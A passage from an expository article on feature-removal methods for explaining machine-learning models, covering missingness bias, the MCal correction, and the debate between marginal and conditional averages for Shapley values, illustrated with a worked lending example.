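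Jain and colleagues addressed this problem by switching to a different type of network, the vision transformer. It cuts an image into squares and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that records the square's content and position. It can process any set of tokens, so removing a region means leaving out its tokens. With a small transformer called ViT-S, predictions stayed spread across the classes and often did not change when large parts of the image were removed. In the flatworm example, ViT-S predicted either the right label or "sea slug".

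As a basic test of explanations, they also removed the regions that each explanation ranked highest and recorded how often the prediction changed. For ResNet-50, LIME's explanation of the network itself did no better than an explanation of a different network, or even a random list of regions. For ViT-S, removing the regions ranked highest by the network's own explanation changed the most predictions, followed by using an explanation of the same architecture trained from a different random start.

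This comparison changes both the model and the removal method, since ResNet-50 had black squares and ViT-S had missing tokens. Jain and colleagues note that transformers are generally more robust to covered regions, so not all of the difference comes from the removal method. The perfect consistency of LIME's explanations across the eight colours is also no evidence of accuracy, because dropping tokens doesn't involve a fill colour. The idea still caught on, and *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) repeats the contrast with further examples and treats token dropping as free of missingness bias.

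Developers who can't switch to a transformer can retrain their existing model on inputs with some features missing. When Jain and colleagues retrained their networks with half the image patches missing, ResNet-50 became much more stable when patches were removed, while ViT-S hardly changed.

### Correcting the outputs

Retraining a large model is expensive, and someone who only has access to a model through a company's interface can't do it at all. Sridhar and colleagues propose a much lighter fix called MCal. It leaves the model alone and adjusts its logits, the raw scores (one per class) that the model turns into probabilities. If $z$ is the list of $m$ logits, MCal replaces it with

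$$R_\theta(z) = Wz + b,$$

where $W$ is an $m \times m$ matrix and $b$ is a list of $m$ numbers. For brain scans with four classes, that makes 20 numbers to learn. To learn them, they take pairs of a complete input $x$ and a copy $x'$ with features removed, and minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{CrossEntropy}\bigl(R_\theta(f(x')),\ \text{Class}(f(x))\bigr)\bigr].$$

Cross-entropy is a standard penalty for giving low probability to a target class. Here the target is the class the original model predicted for the complete input, whether or not that prediction was correct.

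This objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. The solution is never unique, though, because adding the same row to every row of $W$ changes no probability. Sridhar and colleagues therefore slightly overstate the result when they say that training is guaranteed to reach the same solution each time. Training is fast, taking five seconds or less in their example runs.

The size of the bias depends on how many features we remove, so one recommendation is to have a separate correction for each removal rate, such as 10 per cent and 20 per cent, and to use the one closest to the actual rate.

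They tested MCal on eight medical datasets: three of images with a vision transformer, two of exam questions with the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three of tables with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. To remove features, they painted patches black, replaced words with a made-up filler word, and set table entries to their means. Their results, as KL divergences averaged over removal rates, include these:

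| Dataset | No correction | Different replacement | Retraining | Architecture | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.0074 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.0088 |
| BreakHis (breast tissue) | 0.187 | 0.420 | 0.022 | 0.154 | 0.0043 |
| MedQA (exam questions) | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
| MedMCQA (exam questions) | 0.189 | 0.259 | 0.152 | 0.140 | 0.0090 |
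| PhysioNet (table) | 0.117 | 0.120 | 0.0056 | 0.081 | 0.0050 |
| Breast Cancer (table) | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.0057 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |
| Cardiotocography (table) | 0.106 | 0.070 | 0.0066 | 0.285 | 0.0034 |

"Different replacement" means filling removed parts of an image with the mean colour and deleting removed words from text. "Architecture" means using the model's own way of handling missing features. For the transformer and Llama, this is hiding the removed tokens, and for XGBoost, it is the built-in treatment of missing values.

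MCal has the lowest bias on every dataset except the brain scans, where retraining does better. MCal had some advantage in this comparison because it used a separate correction for each removal rate, while the retrained model was trained at a rate of one half and then tested at every rate. In an appendix, Sridhar and colleagues report that a single correction for all rates usually does worse than retraining. They describe both of the first two columns in the three tables as replacement with the mean, yet the numbers in those columns differ by up to 0.04, so other differences of that size may mean little.

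The architecture column is surprising given Jain and colleagues' results. Hiding tokens barely reduced the bias on two of the image datasets and slightly increased it on brain scans. The tasks differ a good deal, since a scan has only a handful of possible labels and one of them is "no tumour", but it still seems unsafe to assume that dropping tokens always removes the bias. XGBoost's built-in handling of missing values more than doubled the bias on two of the tabular datasets. It sends a case with a missing value down a default branch of each tree, and perhaps the training data had too few missing values to make that default sensible.

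On the exam questions, retraining barely helped, and deleting words made results worse on one dataset and slightly better on the other. MCal did far better on both. Sridhar and colleagues also applied it to GPT-4o-mini, which they could use only through OpenAI's API, and looked at LIME's scores for words in a few MedQA questions. In a question with four drugs as options, MCal raised the score for "hematuria" (blood in the urine) and lowered it for "suprapubic", which only names a part of the body. They call this change potentially meaningful but say medical experts need to check it.

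The MCal paper reports that, for brain scans, the corrected model also leads to better explanations from LIME and SHAP. When only the highest-ranked features were kept, the model's confidence fell less than it did before the correction. It also fell less when those features were removed, which the paper counts as robustness. I don't find this very persuasive, because MCal trains the outputs to stay the same when features are removed, and a model that gave the same output for every input would get a perfect score on both tests.

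### Whether the corrected output still explains the original model

With two classes, MCal reduces to $a\ell + c$, where $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ is the log-odds of the model's output $p$. In the lender example, we remove the job feature from every applicant with a baseline of 0, as before, so the model outputs 0.3 for applicants with savings and 0.1 for the others. With complete information, the lender approves six out of seven applicants with savings and one out of three without. Minimising the cross-entropy gives $a \approx 1.84$ and $c \approx 3.35$, and the corrected outputs match those approval rates exactly, at about 0.86 and 0.33.

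The lender now approves everyone with savings, which is 70 per cent of applicants, the same share as before. Missingness bias has fallen from 1.20 to zero. But the decision is wrong for the one in five applicants who have a job or savings but not both. The measure doesn't detect these errors because it compares overall proportions, not individual cases. Sridhar and colleagues have better evidence than this measure alone, because they also report that the correction improved accuracy at every removal rate. This suggests the logits still contained useful information about the kept features, which supports their view that the bias is often superficial.

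For our applicant with a job and savings, removing the job lowered the output from 0.9 to 0.3 before the correction, but lowers it only to 0.86 afterward. The correction doesn't change the lender's model. The output stays high because people with savings usually have steady jobs, a pattern MCal learned from the model's decisions on complete inputs. In general, the correction can at best use the logits for the incomplete input to estimate the probability that $f$ would choose each class given the complete one. This is close to what a surrogate model does, except that MCal gets information about the kept features only through those logits.

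The correction satisfies invariance because it only uses $f(x_S, r_R)$. But it violates the extension condition if we also apply it to the applicant's complete input, because her score changes from 0.9 to 0.999, and we would be explaining a number that the lender never used. We could fix this by applying the correction only when features are missing. But then we would subtract 0.86, the share of savers whom the lender approves, from 0.9, the estimated chance that she repays, and the difference would be hard to interpret.

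Sridhar and colleagues instead intend people to use the corrected classifier for predictions as well as explanations. They acknowledge that MCal "fundamentally alters" the classifier, but report that the corrected version is at least as accurate on complete inputs. The extension condition holds for the corrected model, which is the one that needs explaining if a hospital switches to it. If the hospital keeps diagnosing patients with the original model, the explanations describe a different model.

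## Averaging over values drawn without regard to the kept features

We can replace a removed feature with many different values, run the model on each, and average the outputs. The lender then has to decide how often to use each value for unknown savings, rather than whether 0, 0.7 or 1 represents them best. The simplest approach is to ignore the kept features when deciding this. An applicant with a steady job then gets the same mix of replacement savings as one without, even though people with steady jobs have savings more often. The replacements don't depend on the removed values either, so both conditions for a subset extension hold.

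### Drawing the replacement values

The 2010 version of IME, as Covert and colleagues describe it, makes every possible value of a removed feature equally likely. If $u_i$ is the uniform distribution over the range of feature $i$, then

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{\prod_{i \in R} u_i(X_i)}\,[f(x_S, X_R)].$$

We replace the value of each removed feature with a separate random draw. For a yes/no feature, we toss a fair coin. For a continuous feature, we draw a number between its lowest and highest possible values. We then run the model on the kept values and the draws together, and average the outputs over many repetitions.

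The uniform average depends on the data only through each feature's range, so two lenders who use the same model for very different customers can get the same explanation. But one unusual customer can distort the average. If incomes range from zero to £5 million but only one applicant earns £100,000 or more, 98 per cent of the draws are higher than everyone else's income.

QII, short for Quantitative Input Influence, draws each removed feature according to how often its values occur in the data:

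$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{\prod_{i \in R} p(X_i)}\,[f(x_S, X_R)].$$

The marginal distribution of a feature, $p(X_i)$, is its distribution when we ignore all the other features. To sample from the product of marginals, we copy the job status of one randomly chosen applicant and the savings of another.

KernelSHAP instead copies all the removed values from the same applicant, so the draws follow the joint marginal distribution $p(X_R)$:

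$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}_{p(X_R)}\,[f(x_S, X_R)] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x_S, x_R^{(k)}).$$

Here $x_R^{(k)}$ contains the removed features' values in row $k$ of the data. Taking these values from the same row preserves the relationships among the removed features and breaks only their relationship with the kept ones. Permutation tests use the same distribution for one feature at a time, with a single draw for each case.

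If we keep the applicant's steady job and remove her savings, the uniform average is $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.7$. Both marginal versions give $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.78$, because 70 per cent of applicants have savings. The two marginal versions can differ only when we remove at least two features. If we remove both her job and her savings, the product version gives 0.618 and the joint version gives 0.64.

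| Distribution | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Job's Shapley value | Savings' Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.275 | 0.175 |
| Product of marginals | 0.618 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.171 | 0.111 |
| Joint marginal | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.1 |

The two marginal versions differ by 0.022, which is the interaction coefficient in the lender's formula, 0.2, multiplied by the covariance of the two features, $0.6 - 0.49 = 0.11$. The difference would be zero if the features were unrelated or if the model only added up their effects.

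With the product of marginals, the lender's formula gives the same numbers as it did with the mean as its baseline. Here the decision tree gives them too, because we never run either model on a savings value of 0.7.

In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) note that the uniform and product versions treat the removed features as independent of one another, whereas the joint version only ignores their dependence on the kept features. They suggest that this milder assumption may be why the joint version is more common. From here on, "marginal average" means the joint version.

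### An average over many baselines

Copying the removed values from another applicant amounts to using that applicant as a baseline. The marginal average is therefore the average of the baseline method over everyone in the data, and, as Chen and colleagues point out, the same holds for the Shapley values. For our applicant with a job and savings, the calculation looks like this:

| Baseline applicant | Share | Job's Shapley value | Savings' Shapley value |
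|---|---|---|---|
| Job, savings | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Job, no savings | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| No job, savings | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| No job, no savings | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Weighted average | | 0.16 | 0.1 |

Averaging reduces the blind spot of a single baseline. The refused applicant with neither a job nor savings, who got zero for both features with a baseline of zero, now gets $-0.34$ for the job and $-0.2$ for savings. But baseline applicants who share her value for a feature still add nothing to that feature's score, so common values tend to get smaller scores than rare ones.

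The people we average over also affect the answer. If the lender compares our successful applicant only with others it approved, all of whom have steady jobs, her job gets 0 and her savings get about 0.06. If it compares her with refused applicants, her job gets 0.53 and her savings get 0.2. Chen and colleagues treat this as a way to ask more specific questions, such as why an older man's predicted risk of death differs from that of other older men.

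### Why the marginal average might be the right quantity

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017, they defined $F$ as the conditional average, which draws replacements that fit the kept features. This is hard to compute, so they used the marginal average as an approximation, on the assumption that the features were independent. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was the right quantity all along, and that attempts to bring it closer to the conditional average make it worse. Their argument has four steps:

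1. We want to know what caused the model's output. The inputs to a program are causes of its output, whatever causes what in the outside world.
2. The inputs are distinct from the real attributes they describe. They normally match, but we can set any input to any value without changing the others.
3. Keeping $x_S$ means setting those inputs to their observed values. This is an intervention, and it leaves the remaining inputs with their ordinary joint distribution.
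4. The expected output after this intervention is the marginal average.

The third step depends on the difference between setting a value and observing it. If we learn that an applicant has a steady job, the chance that she has savings rises from 70 per cent to about 86 per cent. But if a clerk types "steady job" on every application form, true or not, 70 per cent of the forms still list savings. In the notation of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causal inference, setting a variable is written with the word "do":

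$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_R)].$$

Here $Y$ is the program's output, not whether the applicant repays. The equation holds whether jobs lead to savings, savings lead to jobs or something else leads to both. The clerk's typing also doesn't change how the untouched fields relate to each other, which is a reason to prefer the joint marginal to the product of marginals.

One attractive consequence is that a feature the program never uses gets an attribution of exactly zero, which the conditional average does not guarantee.

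Janzing and colleagues also tested the methods on linear models, for which they considered the correct attribution of feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $\alpha_j$ is the feature's coefficient. In one set of simulations, they drew three or ten related features from normal distributions and set some of the coefficients to zero. In another, they used 10,299 smartphone recordings of people's movements, and in each of 1,000 runs they picked four of the 561 features at random and trained a linear model to predict one from the other three. The marginal average came closer than the conditional average to the attribution they considered correct, and was most precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

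These experiments can't settle the dispute, though, because anyone who prefers the conditional average would reject the benchmark. In a linear model, adding feature $j$ changes the marginal average by $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ whatever other features we keep, so the feature's marginal Shapley value equals the benchmark by definition, apart from sampling error.

### Which steps the critics reject

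Most supporters of the conditional average think the average should answer a different question. Covert and colleagues treat $F(x_S)$ as a prediction made from partial information, and argue that only the conditional average is consistent with the rules of probability. If we know only that an applicant has a steady job, we should take into account that she probably has savings. From this point of view, it doesn't matter that a clerk could type any value into the form, because the question is what to predict from what we know about the applicant.

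In *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, Gnasso (2026) accepts the causal reading of the marginal average but says it answers a different question from the conditional average. He considers the conditional average the relevant one for learning which features carry information about the prediction, given how features occur together in the data. This seems the best way to understand the disagreement. Janzing and colleagues convincingly answer a question about the program, but their argument can't show that everyone who asks for an explanation is asking that question.

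Other critics accept that the question is causal but object to treating the model's inputs separately from the real circumstances they describe. If an applicant found a steady job, her savings would probably grow too, so both inputs would change. Causal Shapley values and related methods account for such effects with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Chen and colleagues describe the marginal average as the special case with no arrows between features. They also note that in most applications nobody knows the graph, which is the main drawback of the methods that rely on one.

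Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) also object to the comparison with an average. Suppose a model adds two independent features, each of which can be 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case we want to explain. If the first feature is 2 in 90 per cent of cases and the second in 10 per cent, the first gets an attribution of 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, even though the model treats them identically. Janzing and colleagues reply that the attributions should differ, because they explain why the output differs from its average, and a value far from its own average contributes more to that difference. This reply works for that question, but it means the attributions describe the population as well as the model. The conditional average gives the same attributions here because the features are independent.

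### Combinations that never occur

The most serious objection is to treating inputs as independently adjustable. A model accepts any combination of inputs, but its developers trained it only on combinations that occur. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model with weight and body mass index as inputs. Keeping a weight of 100 kg and drawing a body mass index of 20 from someone else describes a person 2.24 metres tall. The network that mistook a blacked-out flatworm for a crossword puzzle had a similar problem with inputs unlike its training data.

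The lender's data contain all four combinations of job and savings, so its model was trained on examples of each. But shuffling the savings column raises the share of rows with only one of the two from 20 to 42 per cent. The explanation therefore depends more on these rows than the lender's real decisions do.

Now imagine a different lender whose applicants either have both a job and savings (70 per cent) or have neither (30 per cent). Three models all give 0.9 to the first group and 0.1 to the second, but they differ on the combinations that never occur:

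| Model | Output for job only | Output for savings only | Job's Shapley value | Savings' Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the job | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Uses only savings | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Requires both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The Shapley values are for an applicant with both features. The three models agree on every real applicant, so they can't be told apart from the data, yet their explanations differ completely. This difference is useful for debugging. If the program uses only the job, the explanation should show that, because it will matter if people with jobs but no savings start applying. Chen and colleagues similarly say that the marginal average can show whether a model depends on weight or body mass index.

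A large neural network's outputs for feature combinations missing from the training data may reflect accidents of training rather than anything the developers intended. An explanation based on these outputs still describes the program correctly, but it may have little to do with why real applicants got their scores. Someone can also build a model that uses a feature only for real inputs, so that explanations relying on unrealistic inputs don't reveal its use.

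Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch have raised this objection to permutation tests. Gnasso cites Hooker, Mentch and Zhou's *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021) among the works showing that such draws give a model off-distribution inputs and make correlated features seem more important than they are. According to the paper's subtitle, variable importance "requires at least one more model".

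A simple calculation shows why a second model can make such a difference. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two features plus some noise, and the model has learned this exactly. Each feature has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Shuffling $x_1$ replaces it with an unrelated value $x'_1$, so the average squared error rises by

$$\mathbb{E}[(x_1 - x'_1)^2] = 2.$$

If we instead train a new model without $x_1$, it can recover most of the missing information from $x_2$, and the error rises by only $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. If the features were uncorrelated, the error would rise by 2 when we draw $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$, and by 1 when we retrain.

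This model is correct even for unrealistic inputs, so extrapolation errors can't explain the gap. The larger number measures how heavily the existing model relies on $x_1$. A company deciding whether to stop collecting $x_1$ needs the smaller number, which measures how much accuracy it would lose. With a more flexible model, errors on unrealistic inputs can distort the larger number further.

The problem also appears as a formal assumption in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, which applies the marginal average to the true relationship between features and outcomes instead of to a given program. Estimating that relationship at mixed inputs requires data there, so the paper places limits on the ratio

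$$\omega_S(x) = \frac{p(x_S)\,p(x_R)}{p(x)}.$$

The ratio $\omega_S$ is how many times as often a combination occurs in the mixed inputs as in the data. For the original lender, it is 2.1 for an applicant with a job and no savings. The assumption fails if the mixed inputs include combinations that never occur in the data. It also requires $\omega_S$ raised to some power above 2 to have a finite average over the data. For two features that follow a joint bell curve, this requirement holds only if their correlation is between $-0.5$ and $0.5$. The paper calls the requirement mild, but many real datasets have pairs of features with stronger correlations.

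A lender who only wants to explain its own program doesn't need this assumption, because it can run the program on any combination of feature values. It needs a similar assumption to draw conclusions about who repays.

### What SHAP does by default

According to the same paper, the marginal average has become the dominant choice, and the most widely used software packages use it. Gnasso describes it as the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, the version of SHAP for models built from decision trees. But the default for tree models depends on what the user supplies.

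SHAP's TreeExplainer has a setting called "auto", which became the default in version 0.47 and chooses the removal method based on whether the user passes a background dataset, an optional set of rows to draw replacement values from. If the user passes one, the software computes the marginal average, which the documentation calls "interventional", citing Janzing and colleagues. If the user passes only the model, the software follows each tree and, where a split involves a removed feature, weights the branches by how many training cases went down each. Covert and colleagues describe this as a rough approximation to the conditional average.

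The marginal option was already the default for users who supplied a dataset by 2022, when *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* set out to prove how the algorithm works. A different package, shapiq, uses the path-dependent method for trees by default. So if an analysis only mentions "Shapley values for a tree model", readers can't tell which method the analysts used.

For other models that use tabular data, the user can supply a background dataset, and SHAP fills in the removed features from it and averages the outputs. SHAP's standard tool for this, the Independent masker, uses at most 100 rows by default and takes a sample if the dataset is larger. With 100 random applicants, the lender's estimate of $v(\varnothing) = 0.64$ would have a standard error of about 0.03. That is larger than the 0.022 difference between the joint and product versions, so a user who cares about differences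 of that size needs more rows, which increase the running time proportionally.

The units of the output can also affect the result. For a yes/no classifier built with XGBoost, TreeExplainer averages log-odds by default rather than probabilities. If the lender's model were one of these, keeping the job and removing savings would give average log-odds of about 1.54, which corresponds to a score of 0.82. Averaging the scores themselves gives 0.78. Users can choose probabilities, but only with the interventional option.

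## Averaging over values that fit the kept features

Six in seven applicants with a steady job have savings. The marginal average ignores this and draws savings for only 70 per cent of them. The conditional average draws the removed features from their distribution given the kept ones:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S].$$

With two yes/no features this is easy to compute. We take everyone who matches the applicant on the kept features and average the model's outputs for those people. If we keep her steady job, the matching group is 70 per cent of all applicants, and

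$$F(x_1 = 1) = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5}{0.7} \approx 0.843.$$

This average meets both conditions for a subset extension. Any two applicants with steady jobs have the same matching group, so they get the same number. If we keep every feature, everyone in the group has the same score as the applicant, so the average equals that score. Since the group contains only real applicants, we never run the model on a combination of feature values that doesn't occur.

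| Distribution | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | Job's Shapley value | Savings' Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint marginal | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.1 |
| Conditional | 0.64 | 0.843 | 0.814 | 0.144 | 0.116 |

Covert and colleagues list SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee first defined it, among the methods that use the conditional average. They also list SAGE, which divides a model's accuracy on a whole dataset among its features. When there are many features, or continuous ones, usually few or no examples in the data match the kept features' values, so these methods have to estimate the average.

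### What the rules of probability require

Covert and colleagues argue that the conditional average is the only removal rule consistent with the laws of probability. They read a model's output as an estimate about the outcome $Y$, so the lender's 0.9 is the estimated chance of repayment for someone with a job and savings. $F(x_1 = 1)$ should then be the estimated chance when we know only that the person has a job. We can't choose these estimates separately, because one constrains the other.

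Let $q$ be a distribution over the features, and write $q(y \mid x_S)$ for the estimate $F(x_S)$. When the features are discrete,

$$q(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_R} q(y, x_R \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_R} q(y \mid x_S, x_R)\, q(x_R \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_R} f(x_S, x_R)\, q(x_R \mid x_S).$$

The first step adds up the probabilities of mutually exclusive cases. The second applies the definition of conditional probability. The third uses the extension condition, which makes the estimate equal to $f$ when all features are known. The last expression is the conditional average under $q$, so there is exactly one subset extension for each $q$. The paper proves this for classifiers, and separately for models that predict the expected value of a number.

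We can check the lender's rules against this. Before the lender knows anything about an applicant, its estimate is the overall mean, 0.64. Under the conditional average, learning whether she has a steady job will change the estimate to 0.843 with probability 0.7 or 0.167 with probability 0.3, which still averages 0.64. Under the marginal average, the two estimates are 0.78 and 0.24, with the same probabilities, and they average 0.618. A lender using the marginal average would know in advance that learning the applicant's job status will lower its estimate by 0.022 on average, which is incoherent because it could have lowered the estimate already.

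No other choice of $q$ makes the conditional average match the joint marginal version here. To get 0.78 and 0.24 from the conditional average, $q$ must give savings a probability of 0.7 whether or not the applicant has a job. To match the numbers for savings alone, it must also give a job a probability of 0.7 whether or not the applicant has savings. The two features are then independent under $q$, which makes the overall mean 0.618, but the joint marginal version gives 0.64.

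The product of marginals does set it to 0.618, so this method passes, with a $q$ in which jobs and savings are unrelated. The uniform version of IME also passes, with a $q$ in which all four kinds of applicant are equally common. Covert and colleagues even count fixed baselines as consistent, with a $q$ that puts all its weight on the baseline. This last case is close to a technicality, because if the baseline is an applicant with no job and no savings, then nobody has a job under $q$, and the laws of probability don't constrain what we predict for someone who has one.

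So the uniqueness result leaves the choice of $q$ open, and we need another premise to get to the conditional average under the real distribution of applicants. Covert and colleagues call this the natural choice. It is hard to justify predicting repayment as if jobs and savings were unrelated when we know they are related. The earlier premise, that $F$ should be a prediction, is easier to reject. Janzing and colleagues treat keeping a feature as setting an input, so they have no reason to want their numbers to behave like the beliefs of someone learning facts one at a time.

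### Information in the kept features

Suppose the model $f$ is optimal, so that $f(x)$ is the true probability of the outcome given $x$. The conditional average $F(x_S)$ is then the true probability given $x_S$ alone, which is the best possible prediction from the kept features. Covert and colleagues show that under this assumption every removal-based explanation measures a standard quantity from probability or information theory.

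For example, we can watch the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what actually happened. Up to a constant, this equals

$$\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x_S)}{p(y)},$$

the pointwise mutual information, which measures how much less surprising the outcome is once we know $x_S$. If our applicant repays, knowing about her job makes this less surprising by $\log_2(0.843/0.64) \approx 0.40$ bits. Knowing about her savings as well brings the total to 0.49 bits.

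Averaging over all applicants and outcomes gives the mutual information between the kept features and repayment. It is 0.31 bits for the job, 0.22 bits for savings and 0.38 bits for both together. The first two add up to more than the third because the job and savings give some of the same information about repayment.

These figures describe repayment only if the lender's model is exactly right. Covert and colleagues call this assumption optimistic and say it rarely holds, though they point out that training brings models closer to meeting it. We can avoid the assumption by measuring how much information the kept features carry about the model's output instead. If a coin landed heads with the probability the model predicts for each applicant, the job would carry 0.31 bits of information about the coin flip, however badly the model predicts repayment.

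### How people imagine alternatives

The other support for averaging comes from norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986. According to the theory, people judge how normal an outcome is by comparing it with cases that they remember or imagine, holding some features of the situation fixed and letting others vary. Covert and colleagues compare the fixed features to the kept ones and the varying features to the removed ones, which gives a reason to average over many values for the removed features instead of picking one.

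Norm theory doesn't specify how often people should imagine each value. Under the theory, people with different experiences can have different ideas of what is normal. Luke Merrick and Ankur Taly, who favour drawing replacements without regard to the kept features, appeal to the same theory.

To choose the distribution, Covert and colleagues draw on the downhill rule, from a 1982 study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people mentally undo a bad event. People tended to undo it by removing something surprising or otherwise making the story more coherent. The conditional average also gives more weight to coherent alternatives. For an applicant without a job, it gives savings a weight of one third, whereas the marginal average gives savings a weight of 0.7.

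The resemblance is loose. Kahneman and Tversky's participants changed something about the story, whereas most of the weight in the 0.843 comes from applicants who, like ours, have savings. The rule also describes which alternatives come easily to mind, and these might not make the best explanation. Covert and colleagues call their review of the psychology "far from comprehensive".

Treating an average as the normal case is also a problem. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) draws on research which finds that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. Kumar and colleagues argue that someone who understands the situation might never have expected the average outcome. In our example, Shapley values under the conditional average explain why the score was 0.9 rather than 0.64, but no applicant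 scores 0.64.

### Credit for a feature the model never uses

Suppose the lender replaces its model with $g(x) = x_1$, which outputs 1 for anyone with a steady job and 0 for everyone else. The program never reads the savings field. For the applicant with both features, the two averages give these numbers:

| Distribution | $v(\varnothing)$ | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $v(\{1,2\})$ | Job's Shapley value | Savings' Shapley value |
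|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.7 | 1 | 0.857 | 1 | 0.221 | 0.079 |

Savings get a credit of 0.079 under the conditional average although they have no effect on the program. The credit comes entirely from the ordering in which we add savings first, because savings add nothing once we know whether the applicant has a job. Before we know that, learning that she has savings raises the chance that she has a job from 70 to about 86 per cent.

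This doesn't contradict the fairness condition that a player who contributes nothing gets nothing. That condition applies to the game $v$, where savings do contribute, because $v(\{2\})$ is larger than $v(\varnothing)$. Sundararajan and Najmi proposed a stricter condition, called Dummy, under which a feature must get zero if changing it never changes the model's output. The marginal average satisfies Dummy, but the conditional average doesn't.

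Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) produced the same effect with real health records in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Using a US survey of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict who would die within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Body mass index got no credit under the marginal average, as must be the case for any feature the model doesn't use, but it did get credit under the conditional average, which reduced the other features' shares.

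The conditional average also has the opposite weakness, since it can give the same explanation for models that work differently. In the earlier lending example, every applicant has either both features or neither, and the three models agree on all of them. The marginal average explained each model differently, but the conditional average gives the job 0.12 and savings 0.12 in all three cases, because it depends only on what a model does with actual applicants. It therefore can't be used to find out which field the program reads, but nobody can change the explanation by altering how the program treats combinations of features that no applicant has.

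### Two senses of "remove"

Whether the 0.079 is a mistake depends on what we mean by removing a feature. We might mean stopping its value from reaching the program, or setting aside our knowledge that the value was observed. Covert and colleagues mean the second when they say the aim is to "subtract the fact that it was observed".

Suppose we remove the job from $g$ and keep savings. If we cut the input, the program receives job values unrelated to this applicant, and its average output is 0.7 whether or not she has savings. If we only forget that she has a job, we can still guess from her savings that she probably has one, so we expect an output of about 0.857.

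The same difference affects the job input, which the program does use. If we keep savings, cutting the job input lowers the output by 0.3, but forgetting the job lowers our expectation of the output by only 0.143, because we can still mostly infer her job from her savings. The 0.3 measures how much the program relies on the job input, and the 0.143 measures how much knowing her job changes our expectation once we know her savings.

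For some purposes, such as auditing for discrimination, the conditional average is more useful. Kumar and colleagues mention redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in certain neighbourhoods and so turned away black applicants without referring to race. A program that did the same would have no race input to remove, but the conditional average would still assign importance to race because neighbourhood predicts it. It would also do so if race were merely correlated with a feature that lenders have good reason to use. An auditor who finds that race has importance therefore knows that outputs differ between groups, but still has to find out why. Chen and colleagues add that simpler tools, such as checking which inputs correlate with the sensitive feature, can also find proxies.

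### An extra copy changes the shares

If a feature can get credit without being an input to the model, we have to decide which features to include in the explanation. Kumar and colleagues show that this decision affects the results even when the extra feature contains no new information, such as an exact copy of an existing feature.

Suppose the lender's database records savings twice, under two names. Any group of features that includes either record has the same conditional average as one that includes both. With three players instead of two, the Shapley formula gives

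$$\phi_{\text{job}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,[v(\text{job}) - v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac{2}{3}\,[v(\text{job, savings}) - v(\text{savings})],$$

since the job now comes first in only a third of the orderings and follows at least one record of savings in the rest. For our applicant under the lender's original model, the job's share falls from 0.144 to 0.125. Each record of savings gets 0.068, and together they get 0.135, compared with 0.116 before. No prediction has changed, and neither has anything we know about the applicant.

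The marginal average avoids this if the program reads only one of the two records, because the unread record gets zero and doesn't affect the rest. If the program reads both, we have to run it on applicants whose two records contradict each other.

Kumar and colleagues worry that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different numbers because only one included a redundant feature. One remedy they discuss, from Frye and colleagues, counts only orderings in which causes come before their effects, so a copy that always comes after the original gets no credit. This requires knowing which feature is the cause, and Kumar and colleagues consider such heavy dependence on how much we know a significant limitation.

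They call the choice between the two averages a "catch-22" because the conditional average requires extra modelling of how the features relate, and the marginal average requires running the model on off-distribution inputs. They conclude that Shapley values are a poor general solution for measuring feature importance.

### True to the model or true to the data

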